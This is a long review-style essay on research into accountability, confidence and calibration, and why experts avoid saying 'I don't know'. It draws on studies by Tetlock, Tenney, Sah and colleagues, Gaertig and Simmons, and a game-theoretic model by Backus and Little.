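Irrelevant facts weakened everyone's predictions, but they weakened the accountable students' predictions much more. An accountable student who knew that Robert studied 31 hours a week and that he was cheerful predicted almost the same grades for him as for anybody else. The same happened when the students estimated how likely a man in therapy was to be a child abuser. On an 11-point scale, the anonymous students' average prediction was 2.35 points from the midpoint without irrelevant facts and 1.45 points with them. The accountable students' average went from 2.55 points to 0.45.

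These numbers could mean that accountable students thought differently, or that they chose answers near the middle because those are easier to defend. The other rows of the table help to separate these explanations. Students who were only trying to give defensible answers should stay near the middle whatever the evidence. But when the students knew only the hours of study, those who expected an interview made predictions just as extreme as the others did, and when several facts pointed the same way, their predictions were more extreme. So they were using the evidence more, including evidence they should have ignored.

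The students' written thoughts help to explain this. One student reasoned that Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would lower his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person must be superficial. Among students who received the irrelevant facts, those with more complex thoughts made weaker predictions, but complexity explained only part of the effect of accountability.

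The design is less conclusive about the students' confidence. Those who expected an interview were slightly less sure of their predictions overall, with average ratings of 4.39 against 4.71 for Robert and 4.42 against 4.71 for the man in therapy. General caution could explain this, because the drop didn't clearly depend on what the students had learned. The study also didn't compare the ratings with the grades of a real student like Robert, so we don't know whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

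The students may also have had a sensible reason to use the irrelevant facts. People don't usually mention someone's tennis habits when asked about his grades, so a listener may assume that they matter. Children make a similar assumption when an adult asks whether milk is bigger than water. But the experimenters had warned the students that the information might not be useful, which makes this a weaker excuse. Tetlock and Boettger concluded that the kind of thinking that reduced overconfidence in the personality experiment produced a form of underconfidence here.

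### Lower marks for one's own essay

An audience also makes people more modest when they judge their own work. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, 2002), 77 students at the University of North Carolina wrote a page on whether the United States should explore Mars, then graded their own essays for qualities such as clarity and logic. Some expected to defend their grades in a ten-minute conversation with a graduate student who had won prizes for writing. The others identified themselves only by a number and believed that the grades would go to researchers at another university. On a scale from 1 to 9, the accountable students gave themselves 6.31 on average and the anonymous ones 6.82, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

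In three further experiments, the researchers found that the students gave themselves lower grades because someone could connect the grades with them. Being identifiable led the students to expect an evaluation, which turned their attention to the weaknesses of their essays. The effect wasn't explained by the expert's status or by his being a particular person rather than a vague group of researchers.

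This finding complicates the other experiments, because Tetlock's participants who didn't have to give reasons were also anonymous. Some of the difference between his groups may therefore come from being known by name. The essay experiment compared the students' grades only with one another, so the accountable students were more accurate if the essays deserved a 6 but less accurate if they deserved a 7. Sedikides and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure can't separate what people privately believed about their essays from how they wanted to appear.

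### Less sure, but no more often right

In some studies, accountability affected people's confidence but not their accuracy. Ruscio (2000) had 112 people make clinical predictions, a task on which people tend to be very overconfident. Accountability improved their confidence judgments in some versions of the task but was unrelated to the accuracy of their predictions. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also found no gain in accuracy when people had to explain how they had reached their judgments. These people were better calibrated in one experiment and had better resolution in another, meaning that their confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones.

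The difference between these two benefits affects what people should do when they are unsure. Suppose a student says she is 80% sure of every answer but is right only 60% of the time. If the prospect of an interview makes her say 60% instead, her calibration becomes perfect. On a test with an error penalty of 3, where she should answer only if she is more than 75% sure, she would now leave every question blank. She would then score nothing on the questions she could have got right, because lowering her confidence equally on every answer doesn't help her identify them.

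Even the loss of confidence may not last. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, taught 144 people in Berlin to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length and number of spots. Each person made 250 estimates with feedback, and after each one guessed how far off they were. One group had to explain 20 of their estimates, chosen at random, clearly enough for another person to reproduce them. Having to explain made no difference to how accurately people learned the task or how they approached it. A second experiment with 110 people in Basel, in which the bugs followed a simpler rule, found no evidence of improvement either.

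In both experiments, people became slightly less confident just after explaining an estimate, but on the next trial they were about as confident as before. In Berlin, explaining 20 answers didn't teach people to doubt later ones. In the final test there, where nobody had to explain anything, the explaining group expected to miss by 3.3 units on average and the ordinary control group by 3.4. Their typical errors were 6.2 and 5.5. The error measure gives extra weight to large misses, which slightly exaggerates the gap between expected and actual errors, but both groups seem to have remained overconfident.

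This may have been a weak form of accountability, because participants never expected to meet the person who would read their explanations. Everyone also earned money for accurate estimates and saw the right answer after each training trial, so the comparison group had plenty of reason to be careful too. Hoffmann and colleagues mention both points and don't rule out a larger effect from a face-to-face interview.

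### Judging the reasoning or the result

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found these benefits for calibration and resolution when people answered for their reasoning (process accountability), but not when they answered for their results (outcome accountability). They compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, because it adds pressure but gives no advice. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviewed this research and found that laboratory experiments mostly favoured process accountability. For example, it led people to search for information more thoroughly and made them less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action.

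Patil and colleagues doubted that these results would hold in real organisations. In most of the experiments, people under process accountability didn't know what the evaluators counted as good reasoning, so they had to prepare for any objection. An employee whose company has a fixed procedure can follow it instead, even when it's a bad one. The two groups may also have differed in how respected they felt, and not only in what they had to answer for. People under process accountability usually expected an interview about how they had reached their decisions, which may have made them feel that their views mattered, while many of those under outcome accountability expected only a bonus for good results.

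Most of these experiments also lasted a single session, which left little time to learn from mistakes. Chang, Tetlock and colleagues ran a much longer comparison in a forecasting tournament from August 2014 to June 2015. The 1,850 forecasters in the main comparison could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They gave probabilities and could revise them until the answer was known. The researchers told one group that they would be judged only on accuracy, another only on the quality of their reasoning, and a third on both equally. All three groups received the same training, and some forecasters in each worked in teams.

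The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. A forecaster who gives an event a 75% chance of happening, and therefore a 25% chance of not happening, scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if it happens. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who is 70% sure can expect a score of 0.42 if she says 70%, but a worse one of 0.60 if she says 100%. Unlike a test without penalties for wrong answers, outcome accountability of this kind therefore doesn't reward bluffing.

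When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the forecasters who answered for accuracy had a mean score of 0.28, where lower is better. Those who answered for their reasoning had 0.33, those who answered for both had 0.30, and a separate group with no accountability had 0.41. Among individual forecasters, the gap between the accuracy and reasoning groups was only about 0.02 over the whole season, and it wasn't significant on a second measure of accuracy. The two groups did about equally well on early questions, but the accuracy group did better on later ones.

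Several things besides accountability could have contributed to these differences. The forecasters without accountability joined through press coverage of earlier tournaments and had no training. Lack of training probably didn't explain their poor score, because untrained forecasters who had to answer for their accuracy scored 0.27. But the group without accountability also received no feedback on its forecasts, so comparing it with the others can't separate the effect of accountability from the effect of feedback.

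The comparison between outcome and process accountability has a similar problem. Forecasters who answered for accuracy received new Brier scores about three times a month and could see how they ranked. Those who answered for their reasoning learned how each event turned out, but got detailed accuracy scores only after the season. Their monthly process scores reflected how often they updated their forecasts, how many links they included, and how useful other forecasters found their explanations. A forecaster could therefore improve her process score without getting better at judging her own doubt. Brier scores also combine calibration with resolution, so the overall results don't show which of the two improved.

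Process accountability did help people share what they knew. Forecasters who read an explanation by someone accountable for their reasoning changed their forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for explanations by people accountable only for accuracy. Across both groups, about 85% of the changes were improvements. But the improvement per change was no larger for explanations from people accountable for their reasoning.

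Outcome accountability is also harder to apply at work than in a tournament, where the organisers choose the questions and the scoring rule. Tetlock and Mellers describe how division managers at the food company Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. Managers of intelligence analysts could similarly raise accuracy scores by adding easy questions or by counting errors as "almost right". People can game process accountability too. American intelligence guidelines from 2007 require analysts to express uncertainty properly, but an analyst could meet such a requirement by adding a routine caveat to every report.

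*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis, combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants, including part of the forecasting tournament. It found no overall difference in performance between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability led to better performance on complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, while process accountability led to better performance on simple ones, by almost a whole standard deviation. This fits the tournament results, but only three of the experiments used simple tasks, and results varied widely among both the simple-task and complex-task experiments. Performance measures ranged from forecasting accuracy to the number of ideas people produced for a new product. The meta-analysis excluded the experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, which lacked the necessary figures, so it offers little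 evidence about calibration.

### When an audience helps

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research and concluded that only quite specific kinds of accountability lead people to think more self-critically. Before forming an opinion, people need to know that they will have to answer for it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care about accuracy and how people reach their judgments rather than about a particular conclusion. Even then, thinking harder doesn't guarantee a better answer, as the predictions about Robert showed. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock added that people must respect the audience and feel free to depart from what they have said before. He said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

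The forecasting tournament complicates the advice to focus on how people reason. In Lerner and Tetlock's review, the main danger of judging people on results was that they would defend bad ones. The forecasters answered many questions and could revise their answers, so they could learn from a mistake as well as defend it. Judging people on results may work better when they get frequent, clear feedback and a fair scoring rule, even if it does harm in a single session.

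*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) cites figures showing that 83% of psychological studies of accountability took place in a laboratory and 73% used students. The paper also reports an adaptation of Tetlock's 1983 experiment in which professional regulators judged a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Regulators who expected to justify their judgment took longer, remembered the facts better and didn't give undue weight to what they had read last. This supports the idea that accountability makes professionals more careful too, but reading more carefully doesn't necessarily make their confidence more accurate.

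*Do the Right Thing* reports less encouraging results from an experiment in which account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Having to answer for their judgments didn't always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could make them favour information that the people they answered to would find acceptable. Unlike Tetlock's students, who often had no idea what their interviewer thought, these professionals probably knew fairly well what their colleagues wanted to hear.

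## Do listeners punish admitted doubt or confident error?

Speakers will learn to hide doubt if listeners think less of people who admit it, and to be careful if listeners think less of people who were sure and wrong. Psychologists have proposed both reactions. In 2004, Price and Stone named the first the confidence heuristic, in which people assume that more confident advice is better, even when they have seen that it wasn't always right. Under the rival calibration hypothesis, listeners trust confident speakers only until they can compare the confidence with the results. After that, they favour people who were sure when right and unsure when wrong.

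Trusting confident people can be reasonable. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that when police test an eyewitness properly, a highly confident first identification of a suspect is surprisingly accurate, while an unconfident one is prone to error. Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, cite a 1982 review that found confidence usually went with better performance, though not strongly.

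But people also trust confidence they know is unfounded. Moore and Bazerman describe an experiment in which researchers told some people that they had done very well on a maths test and others that they had done poorly, regardless of their real scores. The two groups then did about equally well on a second test. Observers who knew that the researchers had chosen at random whom to make confident still bet on the confident group and lost money as a result.

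### Witnesses who get a detail wrong

The first evidence for the calibration hypothesis came from stories about witnesses. For an experiment in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues asked people to judge two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. According to The Psychologist, people at first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

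The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it showed people how far to trust the confident witness when he said "I'm sure", as he had about the accident. The researchers advised anyone who gives testimony or advice to express only as much confidence as they have grounds for. Otherwise, they warned, a single error will cast doubt on the person's other claims.

*The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) reports two further experiments, in which people chose between witnesses who contradicted each other. Their choices depended on whether a witness had been justified in believing what she said, and neither the witnesses' confidence nor their accuracy was enough to explain whom they believed. People seem to develop this way of judging as they grow up. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds considered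 a speaker's confidence and accuracy, but only adults considered whether the two matched.

These experiments made it easy to punish a confident error, because participants read about a couple of made-up witnesses and the researchers pointed out the mistake. In ordinary life, a listener may never learn that the speaker was wrong, or may have to work to find out.

### Guessing weights from photographs

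*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) varied how easily people could check an adviser's accuracy. In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then named a ten-pound range and said how sure he was, and participants could revise their guesses. More accurate guesses gave them a better chance of winning a $100 prize.

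The adviser was fictional, and his stated confidence averaged about 95% for some participants and about 30% for others. On the first five photographs he was either right every time or off by two to four ranges every time, and participants saw the true weight after each guess. He then gave advice on five more photographs without saying how sure he was. Afterward, participants rated him on qualities such as competence and reliability.

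The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, had three versions. In one, participants learned after each guess how close the adviser had been. In another they never found out, and in a third they had to pay to find out. The table shows the adviser's average credibility rating in the version with free feedback.

| Adviser | Study 1, right | Study 1, wrong | Study 2, right | Study 2, wrong |
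|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.00 | 2.23 | 4.41 | 2.39 |
| Unsure | 3.67 | 2.84 | 4.27 | 2.98 |

Being right mattered most. Among advisers who were wrong, the confident one did worse in both studies, by roughly 0.8 standard deviations (a large effect), going by the reported test statistics. Among those who were right, confidence helped by a little under half a standard deviation in the first study and made no significant difference in the second. So when people could see the results, confidence hurt advisers who were wrong more than it helped those who were right.

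Probability supports judging the confident adviser more harshly. An adviser who is right 30% of the time, as the unsure one implied he was, will be wrong five times in a row about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). For an adviser who is right 95% of the time, the chance is about one in three million. A participant who saw the confident adviser miss five times could be practically certain that his percentages meant nothing, but the unsure adviser might just have been unlucky.

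Sah and colleagues also measured how far people followed the advice. If someone first guesses 140 pounds, hears 160 from the adviser and moves to 155, she scores 0.75 because she has moved three quarters of the way. In the first study, people moved 0.84 of the way towards an adviser who had been right and 0.54 of the way towards one who had been wrong. The adviser's confidence made no significant difference in that study, or in the second study when feedback was free. Participants thought less of the adviser who was sure and wrong than of the one who was unsure and wrong, but they didn't clearly follow him any less.

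Without feedback, people rated the confident adviser as more credible than the unsure one (3.54 against 3.20) and moved further towards his advice (0.93 of the way against 0.60). Both differences are about half a standard deviation. Whether he was right had no effect, since nobody could tell. People gave a confident adviser a higher rating, 4.41, when they knew he was right, but they followed his advice about as much as when they couldn't check.

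The version in which participants had to give something up for feedback is closest to everyday life, where people can usually check an expert if they take the trouble. Before each photograph, participants could give up one lottery ticket to find out how accurate the adviser's next piece of advice was. They did so only 22% of the time, and they checked unsure advisers more than confident ones, which was the wrong way round. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% chose feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. On average, the first group chose it 1.58 times out of five and the second 0.63 times, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

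People who didn't buy feedback moved 83% of the way towards the confident adviser and 42% of the way towards the unsure one. Among those who did buy it, confidence made no difference (67% and 68%). Participants chose whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how suspicious they were to begin with. Feedback was also expensive, since a perfect guess earned only two tickets, and it arrived too late to improve the guess it was about. Declining to pay may have been sensible, but it meant that people were least likely to check the adviser who most needed checking.

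### When a bold manner survives the facts

Other studies found no penalty for exposed overconfidence. In three studies by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), participants gave higher status to people who acted confident. Even after participants got clear information about how well everyone had really done, they did not rank overconfident people below those who had judged themselves accurately.

Tenney worked with some of the researchers on the other side of this disagreement to explain it. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) noticed that the witnesses in the earlier stories had stated their confidence in words, while the people in Kennedy's studies had mostly shown it through tone of voice and posture. Anyone can compare "I'm certain" with what happened. A loud voice is harder to check against the outcome, because nobody can tell whether the speaker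 is 60% or 95% sure, or exactly what he is sure of. If he turns out to be wrong, his defenders can point out that he never said he was certain, which Tenney and colleagues call plausible deniability.

In their first experiment, 444 people recruited online chose a partner for a task in which they guessed emotions from photographs of faces. Both candidates had supposedly done a practice round. Half of the participants read what the candidates had said about their own performance. The confident one said he had done better than the vast majority of people, and the cautious one said he had probably scored below average. The other half instead watched half-minute videos of the candidates talking about where they came from. The confident candidate stretched his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly. Participants then learned that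 both candidates had scored below average, and chose again.

The researchers repeated this with two women, and then with two men whom students either read about or met in person. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose the confident person before and after learning how both had performed. It also includes two later experiments that tested the explanation.

| Experiment | How he or she showed confidence | Before | After |
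|---|---|---|---|
| Two men, online | Written claim | 68 | 40 |
| | Manner on video | 69 | 67 |
| Two women, online | Written claim | 69 | 38 |
| | Manner on video | 71 | 66 |
| Two men, in the laboratory | Written claim | 60 | 37 |
| | Manner in person | 66 | 65 |
| Silent work on a tablet | Manner during the task that counted | 83 | 47 |
| | Manner during another task | 77 | 63 |
| Advisers to a manager | Manner plus written claim | 71 | 42 |
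| | Manner, with sound | 83 | 45 |
| | Manner, without sound | 73 | 56 |

Before people knew the scores, a written claim and a confident manner worked about equally well. After they learned the scores, most people dropped the candidate who had made a written claim but kept the one who had only looked sure of himself. In the first experiment, ratings of how much people wanted each partner followed the same pattern. Before the scores were known, the confident candidate led by 0.90 standard deviations with a written claim and 0.75 without one. Afterwards, he trailed by 0.29 with the claim but still led by 0.28 without it.

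The average ratings behind these percentages show that saying one's doubt aloud protected a speaker who then did badly, while merely seeming doubtful did not. On a scale from 1 to 6, the confident man's rating fell sharply both when he had made a claim (from 4.39 to 2.80) and when he hadn't (from 4.12 to 2.82). When the cautious man had said that he probably scored below average, his rating stayed at 3.19 after the news that he had. When he had only looked timid, it fell from 3.07 to 2.45. The two women's ratings followed almost the same pattern, so much of the difference between words and manner came from the cautious candidates.

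A bold manner might also have survived because people find it so attractive that they forgive it. Tenney and colleagues tested this with the tablet experiment in the table. All 536 participants whose answers counted watched the same videos of two men answering questions on a tablet, one who nodded and answered quickly and one who hesitated. Half believed the men were doing the practice round, and half believed they were rating products online. The supposed task affected participants' choices, which it shouldn't have if people simply forgave a bold manner. The nodding man's advantage disappeared when he seemed to be nodding at answers that later proved wrong. When he seemed to be rating products, his lead shrank, but most people still chose him.

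In another experiment, both candidates claimed after the scores came out that they had never been confident in their ability. People found this claim much more believable (by 1.09 standard deviations) from the man who had only acted confident than from the one who had said he was confident.

The advisers in the last experiment each recommended two business decisions, one of which succeeded and one of which failed. The confident adviser seemed sure of both decisions, while the cautious adviser seemed sure of only one. Students who watched with the sound on could match each tone of voice to a decision. They lost trust in the confident adviser after the failure, and 62% said they would believe the cautious one about a further decision. Students who watched without sound noticed the overconfidence but could not connect it with a particular claim. They rated the confident adviser's confidence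 at 4.91 out of 6, against 3.31 for the cautious one, yet 57% would still have believed him about the next decision.

All these people were strangers to the participants, who saw most of them for less than a minute. Colleagues who have worked together for years may know how reliable each other's confidence is, and may be harder to impress. Tenney and colleagues suggest this, and add that job applicants, consultants and presidential candidates are more likely to benefit from boldness. Moore and Bazerman give the example of Joe Biden, who took less risk by promising to "build back better" after the pandemic than he would have by promising a particular rate of economic growth.

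### "I'm not sure" and "seven in ten"

The cautious people in these experiments doubted themselves. A speaker can also be sure of herself but say that an outcome is uncertain, as when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated these two kinds of doubt in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). In 11 studies, 4,806 people received advice, predicted uncertain events such as the results of sports matches, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

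Advisers who began with "I am not sure but" got worse ratings than those who sounded confident, as the confidence heuristic predicts. But people did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for calling one result more likely than another. In her dissertation, *(when) Do Consumers Prefer Uncertainty?*, Gaertig reports that people sometimes even preferred uncertain advice. Moore and Bazerman go further and say the most credible advisers were those who expressed confidence in a probability. An adviser could say she is confident there is an 85% chance of a vaccine by the end of the year.

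Giving a range can also make people more willing to take advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let people choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. The adviser's forecast came either with or without a confidence interval, the range in which the adviser expected the true figure to fall. In all but one of the studies, people favoured the adviser's forecast more often when it came with the interval, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

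This helps explain some of the earlier results. The unsure adviser in the photograph experiments named a single ten-pound range and said he was only 30% sure of it, which sounds like self-doubt. He could have expressed the same belief by giving a wider range and saying he was fairly sure of it. Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest that people would then have thought better of him.

Listeners may also care about where the doubt comes from. In a talk on forecasting, Rude (2023) compared studies in which overly precise experts gained credibility with studies in which experts who gave ranges did at least as well, and asked whether the results differ because of how people see the uncertainty. People intuitively distinguish between what someone could know and what depends on chance. An adviser who gives odds on tomorrow's match seems to understand sport, because nobody can know who will win, while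 one who gives odds on who won yesterday's match just hasn't looked it up. Similarly, adults in the study of piano keys and leaves in Yellowstone sided with the expert who admitted ignorance when nobody could know the answer, but not otherwise.

That admission is also the closest any of these experiments with adults comes to a plain "I don't know". Nobody who advised on weights or matches could abstain. Even the adviser who said he wasn't sure went on to give an answer, which listeners could use and later compare with the result. Being right did most for the advisers' reputations in the photograph studies, and someone who abstains can't be right. It is therefore hard to say from this evidence how adults would treat her. She would probably do better if she explained why the question is hard, as the expert in the leaves study did.

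### Scientists, doctors and the public

A scientist who speaks to the public about a new disease faces both kinds of doubt at once. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022) points out that people must often make public health decisions while the evidence is still very uncertain, so an adviser who waits until she is sure may be too late to help. But many communicators fear that admitting the uncertainty will lose them the public's trust.

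The research Rude brings together gives little support to that fear when experts express doubt as a range. He counts work by van der Bles and colleagues (2020) on public trust in facts and numbers among the studies in which experts who gave ranges seemed more credible in some contexts, or at least no less credible.

Reactions to sports advice are a weak guide to how patients respond to a doctor's uncertainty. A patient with a rash may take "seven in ten of these clear up within a week" as a sign of experience and "I'm not sure what this is" as a sign that he should see someone else, although the doctor may know the same amount in both cases. That would fit the results on sports advice. But patients expect a doctor to know what a rash is, while nobody expects a pundit to know tomorrow's score, and patients may also be frightened.

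Moore and Bazerman's example of a doctor who admitted doubt well is Anthony Fauci, the leading American expert on infectious diseases during the COVID-19 pandemic. He told people to wear masks but said they were "not 100% effective". When asked about children missing school, he said he had no easy answer. Moore and Bazerman believe that this candour earned him the nation's trust. One man's career can't show that, because his decades of expertise and high office could also have earned it, and we don't know how people would have seen him if he had hidden his doubts.

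Intellectual humility means recognising that one's knowledge is limited and that one may be wrong. A systematic review, *The relationship between trust and humility*, found that it led to more trust in some studies but not in others, and that sometimes what mattered was whether the other person perceived it. Being careful in private may therefore not earn trust, because an audience that hears only a scientist's conclusions can't tell that she checked everything twice.

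*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* found that most people trust scientists but rate their integrity more highly than their openness. It recommends that scientists be more receptive to feedback and more transparent about their funding and data, and 83% of respondents wanted scientists to communicate more with the public. The survey didn't test how people react when a scientist admits not knowing something, but it suggests that people could think better of scientists who seem willing to listen.

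### What a speaker would learn

The ratings from the photograph experiments allow a rough estimate of how sure an adviser should be before it pays to sound sure. Suppose her chance of being right is p, and listeners' opinions of her average out over her right and wrong answers. Going by the second study with free feedback, she can expect these ratings:

- if she sounds sure, 4.41p + 2.39(1 − p)
- if she sounds unsure, 4.27p + 2.98(1 − p)

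Sounding sure is better when 0.14p > 0.59(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. That puts the threshold at about 0.81, while the first study's figures put it at 0.65. It works like the threshold for answering a test question, with reputation in place of marks. An adviser who wants a good reputation, and whose listeners see every result, should sound sure only when she is right at least two times in three, and perhaps four in five.

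These numbers are only approximate. Each adviser in the experiments was either always right or always wrong, and listeners may judge a mixed record differently. The threshold also depends on the gap of 0.14 between the two advisers who were right, which is small and could be due to chance. The result is much clearer when listeners got no feedback. They rated the confident adviser about a third of a point higher whether he was right or not, so the threshold falls to zero, and listeners who can't check teach the same thing as an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers.

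An adviser who wants to be followed has less reason to be modest than one who wants to be liked, even when people check her advice. When feedback was free, confidence had no clear effect on how far people followed the advice, so she would lose influence by being wrong, but little more for having sounded sure. If checking costs something, sounding sure gains her influence and also makes people less likely to check her record. She would have reason to be modest only if she cared about the truth for its own sake or expected to meet someone who keeps track of her mistakes.

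Her listeners would also teach her to decide what to claim separately from how firmly to say it. Speaking firmly makes her more credible at first and seldom hurts her later, but a definite claim can embarrass her if it proves wrong. An honest speaker can therefore say "about 70%" firmly, but a less honest one can speak just as firmly and never say anything definite enough to be wrong. Listeners have to ask for a number and remember it to tell the two apart.

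## Why do experts avoid saying it even when their claims can be checked?

Checking what experts say may not stop them from bluffing, even if listeners think less of advisers who were sure and wrong. Economists have studied this with mathematical models of experts who want to seem competent. In *I Don't Know* (2018), Matthew Backus and Andrew Little argue that an expert with nothing to go on will often do better by guessing than by admitting it, even if everyone later finds out whether the guess was right. The version they published in 2020 applies the argument to governments that ask for advice on policies whose effects nobody may be able to predict.

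Backus and Little open with a story from Michael Lewis about Daryl Morey's job interview at the consulting firm McKinsey. The interviewers told Morey he wasn't certain enough of his opinions. When he said this was because he wasn't certain, they replied that clients paid half a million dollars a year and expected him to be sure. The economist Steven Levitt said in 2014 that he could count on one hand the times he had seen someone in a company say "I don't know" in front of their boss when asked a question they might have been expected to answer.

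### A consultant with nothing to report

The model has one expert, one question and one decision maker. For example, a company might ask a consultant whether a higher price would increase its profits. The company doesn't know whether she is competent or whether anyone could answer the question from its sales data. If it has never changed its price, it may have no data on how customers would react.

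A competent consultant learns the answer to an answerable question. If the question is unanswerable, she learns only that nobody could answer it. An incompetent consultant knows that she is incompetent, but she learns nothing about the answer or whether the question can be answered.

A company may later be able to check a consultant's answer to a question that no consultant could have answered at the time. It can raise the price and see what happens, just as everyone eventually learns who won an election that was too close to call.

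After the consultant speaks, the company decides how far to raise the price. Later it may check something, and then it revises its estimate of her competence. In the simplest version of the model, she cares only about that estimate.

### Why she guesses

Suppose 60% of consultants are competent, a third of questions are answerable, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. Out of 100 consultants, 20 are competent and have an answerable question, 40 are competent but have an unanswerable one, and 40 are incompetent.

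If they are all honest, 20 give the right answer and 80 say "I don't know". Bayes' rule, which tells us how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the company's estimate for someone who admits ignorance:

P(competent | "I don't know") = (0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

Admitting ignorance therefore lowers the estimate from 60% to 50%. Giving an answer raises it to 100%, because among honest consultants only competent ones have answers. If the company never checks, anyone can get that 100% by making up an answer, so consultants won't stay honest.

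Now suppose the company does find out whether the answer was right. A guess is right half the time, and then the consultant looks certain to be competent. When it is wrong, the company realises that she was guessing. But the 40 competent consultants with impossible questions know as little about the answer as the 40 incompetent ones, and have as much to gain from a guess. The company has no reason to think the wrong guess came from one group rather than the other, so its estimate is 50%, the same as if she had admitted ignorance. Her expected reputation from guessing is

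0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75,

compared with 0.5 for saying "I don't know". She can gain from a lucky guess and loses nothing from an unlucky one, much like a student taking a test with no error penalty.

The company would soon expect guessing, but consultants would still have a reason to guess. If all 80 consultants without an answer guess, 40 are right by luck, which brings the total of right answers to 60. Competent consultants give 40 of those, so the company's estimate of the chance that a consultant is competent falls to two thirds after a right answer. After a wrong answer it is still a half. A guess therefore leads to an average estimate of about 0.58, which is higher than the 0.5 for saying "I don't know".

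The company makes worse decisions when consultants guess instead of admitting they don't know. Suppose 0 means keeping the old price, 1 means the full increase, and a decision scores 1 minus its squared distance from the best choice. Without any advice, the company should go halfway, which scores 0.75. With honest consultants, it would average 0.80. When those who don't know guess, the company can't tell the 20 consultants who knew the answer from the 40 who were lucky. Answers are then right only 60% of the time and the average score is 0.76, so guessing destroys four fifths of the value of the advice.

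### Checking the question

Backus and Little's remedy is to check whether the question was answerable. A competent consultant facing an impossible question knows the check will show that she was right to say "I don't know", or wrong to answer. An incompetent consultant doesn't know what the check will show. Since only the incompetent are tempted to answer impossible questions, the company can reasonably treat anyone who does as incompetent.

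The table shows the reputation that a consultant without an answer can expect in the example, when the company believes that consultants are honest.

| What the company checks | Consultant | Says "I don't know" | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either kind | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Whether the answer was right | Either kind | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Whether the question was answerable | Competent | 0.60 | 0 |
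| | Incompetent | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Both | Competent | 0.60 | 0 |
| | Incompetent | 0.40 | 0.17 |

If a consultant says "I don't know" and the question was impossible, the company's estimate of the chance that she is competent stays at 60%. If the question was answerable, the estimate drops to zero, because only an incompetent consultant would have said it. The question is impossible two-thirds of the time, so an incompetent consultant who admits ignorance can expect an average estimate of 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4. If she guesses and the company checks only whether the question was answerable, she gets away with it a third of the time. If the company also checks her answer, she has to be right as well. In both cases, she does better to admit ignorance.

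If the company checks only the question and not the answer, a consultant who knows that the answer is "yes" gets the same reputation for saying "no", so reputation gives her no reason to tell the truth. She has a reason if she cares even slightly about whether the company decides well.

The remedy also works less well when most questions are answerable, because an incompetent consultant then takes a greater risk by saying "I don't know". In the example, if the company checks only the question, everyone is honest if at most 37.5% of questions are answerable. With both checks, the limit rises to about 55%. Above the limit, competent consultants can still be honest, but some incompetent ones start to guess. If half of all questions are answerable and the company checks only the question, incompetent consultants guess half the time.

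Easier questions can therefore lead to worse decisions. As the share of answerable questions rises from 37.5% to 50%, the company's average score falls from 0.806 to 0.795. More consultants know the answer, but the company can no longer fully trust any answer it hears.

A company usually needs another expert to check whether a question could be answered. Backus and Little compare this to the work of referees at economics journals, who mostly ask whether a study's data could have revealed the answer, and less often whether the answer is right. They see this as a reason for companies to have experts report to other experts, as technology firms do in their research labs, rather than to product managers who can't judge the work. But reviewers have reputations too, and one who can't tell whether a question was answerable may be as tempted to bluff about that as the consultant was to bluff about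 the answer.

### What the result depends on

The claim that checking answers never produces honesty depends on a rule about what listeners may believe. Backus and Little assume that people with the same incentives behave alike and that the company knows this, so it can't treat a wrong guess as proof of incompetence. If it could, guessing in the example would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, the same as admitting ignorance, and if fewer questions were answerable, admitting ignorance would be worth more than guessing. Backus and Little reject this harsher belief because the company couldn't explain why only incompetent consultants would guess.

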